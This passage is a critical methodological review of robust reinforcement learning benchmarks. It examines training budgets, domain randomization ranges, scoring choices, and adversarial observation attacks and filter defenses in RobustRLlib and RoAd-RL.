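Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm with its native training procedure. This is a sensible way to avoid putting carefully tuned methods at a disadvantage, but it also favors the robust algorithms in several ways.

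ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, the budget in their original release, while plain PPO trained for 2 million. The extra steps can both raise their paired gain and hide part of their cost. ATLA's adversary produces only false observations, and the main grid contains none, so ATLA's gain there reflects either a general kind of robustness or a better-trained policy. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a PPO run of equal length.

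The effect of longer training wouldn't have to be large to matter. Two of the three methods in the first row of the table were trained longer. If 3 million more steps raised PPO's score by 4.5 points (about 200 points of raw return on Walker2d), the family's paired gain would fall from 5.5 to 2.5, the same as the generative family's.

A uniform training budget also has a drawback, since some methods may need more steps to converge. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, left a competing method, ACoE, out of their results because it had not converged after 2 million steps. It is probably best to give each robust method the steps it needs and train the baseline for just as long.

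PPO also uses a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, on every task, while ATLA has separate rates for its policy and its value estimate on each locomotion task. On HalfCheetah, the policy rate is a third of PPO's and the value rate is more than three times PPO's. These choices probably raise ATLA's gain, since tuned settings rarely do worse than a single default. ATLA reuses its Hopper settings on the online maze and the reaching arm, so a much larger gain on the three locomotion tasks than on those two would point to tuning.

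Other robust methods differ from their base learners in ways unrelated to robustness. On the reaching arm, SAC with domain randomization (DR-SAC) uses a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a discount factor of 0.95, while plain SAC uses 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.99. RARL's agent gets an entropy bonus on the reaching arm and in car racing, while plain PPO gets none. This bonus can make a policy somewhat more robust even without an adversary. The paired gain includes the effects of all these differences as well as the effect of the robust training itself.

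Chen and colleagues let RFQI keep its official procedure, including the best-checkpoint rule. Under that procedure, RFQI also learns from about twice as many recorded samples as most of the other offline methods, because its batches are about four times as large and it makes half as many updates. The checkpoint rule can only help RFQI, but it has little effect on the overall result, since even a 10-point bonus for one method would raise the average of 14 robust methods by only 0.7. The rule doesn't affect the paired gains, because they don't include RFQI.

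The imbalance may be reversed in the experiments on a simulated humanoid and on a robot arm that opens a drawer. All five methods use PPO as their base learner and train for the same total number of interactions. For ATLA, this total appears to include the phases in which only the adversary learns. If so, its agent learned from half as much experience as the other agents, which would understate its gain and inflate its cost.

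Chen and colleagues conclude that online robust methods gain more over their base learners than offline methods do, and suggest that fixed datasets limit what an offline method can learn. ATLA's extra training steps can't explain the whole difference, because RARL and DR-SAC trained for as many steps as their base learners and their family has the largest paired gain in the table. Their task-specific settings and DR-SAC's training range may still account for part of the difference.

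### The range for domain randomization

On the locomotion tasks, DR-SAC trains with gravity, body size and actuator gear drawn from 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal. The main grid tests the same three quantities from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal. Of the 72 online locomotion settings, 18 lie exactly on the edge of the training range and 54 lie outside it, up to four times as far from nominal as the edge. DR-SAC has therefore trained on the same kinds of change it is tested on, though most of the test changes are larger. SAC and ATLA were not trained on these changes, so the design probably makes DR-SAC look better relative to them than a test on new kinds of change would.

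People who use domain randomization randomize the quantities they expect to vary, such as gravity or motor strength. The comparison is therefore useful advice for an engineer who knows what to expect, but it doesn't rank methods by general robustness. The smaller experiment on single perturbations is better evidence of general robustness, because DR-SAC also led there under delayed execution, a type of perturbation absent from its training.

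The narrow range also keeps the cost of robustness low. The nominal value lies in the middle of the range, unlike in many RRLS tasks, and in the smooth version of the worked example, quadrupling the range's width multiplies the loss of nominal return by sixteen. If DR-SAC had trained on the full range from 0.6 to 1.4, its nominal return might have been noticeably lower and its scores at level 4 higher.

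However, training on the test range doesn't guarantee higher scores. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and the planning method TD-MPC2 on 18 control tasks with five widths of randomization. For example, body mass was either fixed at its nominal value or varied, from 0.85 to 1.15 times nominal in the narrow setting and from 0.5 to 1.8 times in the widest. They tested every policy close to nominal and in a shifted region, with masses of 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times nominal.

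In tests close to nominal conditions, narrow randomization often did better than training on the nominal environment alone, and wider ranges could reduce that gain. In the shifted region, the two widest ranges covered every test but didn't consistently beat the narrower ones. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, the narrow range did well even though every shifted test lay outside it. Hamed and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which more varied experience makes the learning problem harder and leaves less practice in any one region.

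These results fit the idea that wide training loses performance partly because it fails to find the optimal policy, since an optimal policy for a wider range couldn't do worse than any other policy on average over that range. But the transfer results use only the best run among the training seeds, which favors settings whose results vary a lot between seeds. The published box plots show the spread across 15 test environments, not across training runs. The tests near nominal also don't isolate the nominal environment.

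### What the scores leave out

The gains in RobustRLlib are differences in average return under perturbation. Chen and colleagues define the robust objective as the worst-case return but score every method by an average over settings, which suits domain randomization better than methods built for the worst case. Neither kind of gain measures the cost of robustness, because a paired gain of 5 points could come with a nominal loss of 10 points or with no loss.

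Chen and colleagues ran every policy in the nominal environment but report the nominal scores only in plots. A table of these scores, with the score of the best standard agent on each task, would let readers calculate how much nominal performance each of the 14 methods loses, without new experiments. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robotics text, recommends testing policies in both nominal and held-out settings, because a policy trained on widely varying dynamics may be overcautious even on the nominal robot.

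The cost of robustness would be easy to read on the offline maze and the lunar lander. The normalized score for these two tasks uses IQL's nominal return as its upper reference, so IQL scores 100 in the nominal environment by construction. A robust method that scored 92 there would be 8 points below IQL, and possibly further below the best standard agent.

Return and success rate can also hide safety violations. In the drawer task, PPO with domain randomization and SPiDR, a method that penalizes uncertain safety outcomes, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the permitted budget in 84% of episodes, but domain randomization did so in none.

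### Claimed targets and combined perturbations

Chen and colleagues conclude that the perturbation a method claims to address doesn't reliably predict where it does well. They tested online and offline methods separately in 22 settings on Hopper. Among the online methods, DR-SAC led on its target, dynamics, and ATLA-SA led on its target, observations, but each also led on one other kind of perturbation. Stronger evidence for the conclusion is that other methods with the same targets didn't lead. RARL, for example, also targets dynamics. Among the offline methods, the leader changed from one kind of perturbation to another. These results cover only one robot, and Chen and colleagues note that the ranking depends on the task and the specific perturbation. A method's label is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the perturbations a user expects.

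A further test applied several perturbations at once to ATLA-SA and RORL, which Chen and colleagues describe as the strongest online and offline robust methods. Both fell below half of their nominal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single perturbation did. Of the individual perturbations, changed dynamics did the most damage. On Hopper, delays alone lowered the score by about two thirds.

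The test on Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a goal, is too extreme to show much about the methods. It multiplies the joint damping by a factor between 0.02 and 1,800, drawn on a logarithmic scale, so about 45% of draws give more than ten times the nominal damping. With that much damping, the arm may be unable to do the task under any policy. If so, the low scores reflect the difficulty of the test more than the limits of robust training.

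### RoAd-RL: defenses added after training

Mohan and colleagues studied a narrower problem, in which an attacker alters the agent's observations and a filter between the sensors and the policy is meant to undo the changes. They trained six agents by running DQN, PPO and SAC on both LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, and Highway, a driving task. They tested each agent under three attacks and without an attack, and with seven defenses and without a defense, for 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration ran at five perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

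The attacks use the policy's own gradients to find harmful errors. FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes ten small ones, and JSMA changes only the two most influential numbers at a time. The defenses are simple filters:

- Temporal smoothing replaces each observation with the average of the last three.
- Feature squeezing rounds every number to one of 16 levels.
- Outlier clipping cuts off values far from the recent median.
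- The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one that looked clean.

The score is the area under the curve of return against perturbation size, divided by the same area for the agent without attack or defense. A score of 1 means no loss. The table shows five of the 18 combinations of agent and attack.

| Agent and attack | No defense | Smoothing | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
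|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| LunarLander PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Highway PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defenses did more harm than the attacks. On LunarLander, FGSM lowered DQN's score by about 21%, while clipping and the detector made the return negative. Mohan and colleagues suggest that filters which depend on earlier observations distort the policy's input. They describe smoothing as the most reliable defense, and on LunarLander it recovered 0.16 of the 0.41 that SAC lost under PGD.

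On Highway, however, smoothing nearly halved SAC's score. The attacks had no effect on this agent, so almost the whole loss comes from the filter. The Highway SAC results therefore roughly measure how much each defense lowers the clean score: about 46% for smoothing, 69% for clipping and 84% for the detector. Averaging three observations gives the agent information that is on average one step old, which may explain part of the loss from smoothing.

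The return of each defended agent without any attack would measure the cost of its defense directly. Mohan and colleagues ran those tests, but their results table shows only 126 of the 192 configurations. It omits one of the seven defenses and all the runs without an attack, which make up 48 of the 66 missing configurations. On LunarLander, where the attacks do cause damage, readers can't tell from the table how much of a low return is the cost of the defense and how much is its failure to protect.

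The PPO agents are poor test cases. On LunarLander, PPO's best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN, and the attacks seemed to improve PPO's return by 28% to 47%. Mohan and colleagues warn that this isn't robustness, because small errors can help a weak policy by accident. Dividing by a weak baseline also produces the extreme scores. If an agent's clean return is 20 and a defense lowers it to −300, the ratio is −15. On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 for every attack and every defense, including the ones that ruined SAC. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce this result, and so would look perfectly robust at no cost.

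The benchmark runs many episodes but tests few policies. Mohan and colleagues list one trained agent for each task and algorithm, so the three seeds appear to vary only the test episodes. Another training run of the same algorithm could behave quite differently. The table also has no intervals. All agents used default settings, which may explain PPO's weakness on LunarLander.

### How hard the attacks searched

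In RoAd-RL, attacks of the same nominal size weren't equally strong against all agents. For agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, the size limit applies to each observed number separately, while for SAC it applies to the length of the whole error vector. LunarLander has 8 observed numbers, so at the same limit DQN's errors could be up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long as SAC's. Highway has 25, so the factor is 5. SAC's apparent resistance on Highway could come partly from facing smaller errors.

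PGD also found weaker attacks on the LunarLander DQN than FGSM did, with scores of 0.848 under PGD and 0.793 under FGSM. Every error that FGSM can find lies within PGD's limit, so a thorough PGD search would have done at least as well. Each of PGD's ten steps is a tenth of the limit, so it reaches the edge only if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. The attacks also target the policy without accounting for the smoothing filter. An attacker who knew that the agent averages three observations could plan errors that survive the averaging, so the measured protection from smoothing is at best an upper bound.

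The observation attacks in RobustRLlib are similarly limited. They include random noise and a gradient search for errors that change the policy's output, but not the kind of learned adversary that exposed SA-PPO's weakness. The gradient search also requires a network without memory, while ATLA-SA's policy has a memory of the last 100 steps. ATLA-SA's lead under observation errors therefore comes from fairly mild tests.

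Andam and colleagues show how much a wider search for adversaries can matter. Using their library, advrl, they attacked each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries, while by their count earlier work used 30 to 200. (Their abstract gives an increase of 6 to 14 times, which doesn't match those counts.) The training settings that produced the strongest adversary against one algorithm were often ineffective against another. A study that tunes its adversary on the baseline and uses the same settings against the robust method would therefore overstate the gain from robust training, even if both policies faced the same number of attacks.
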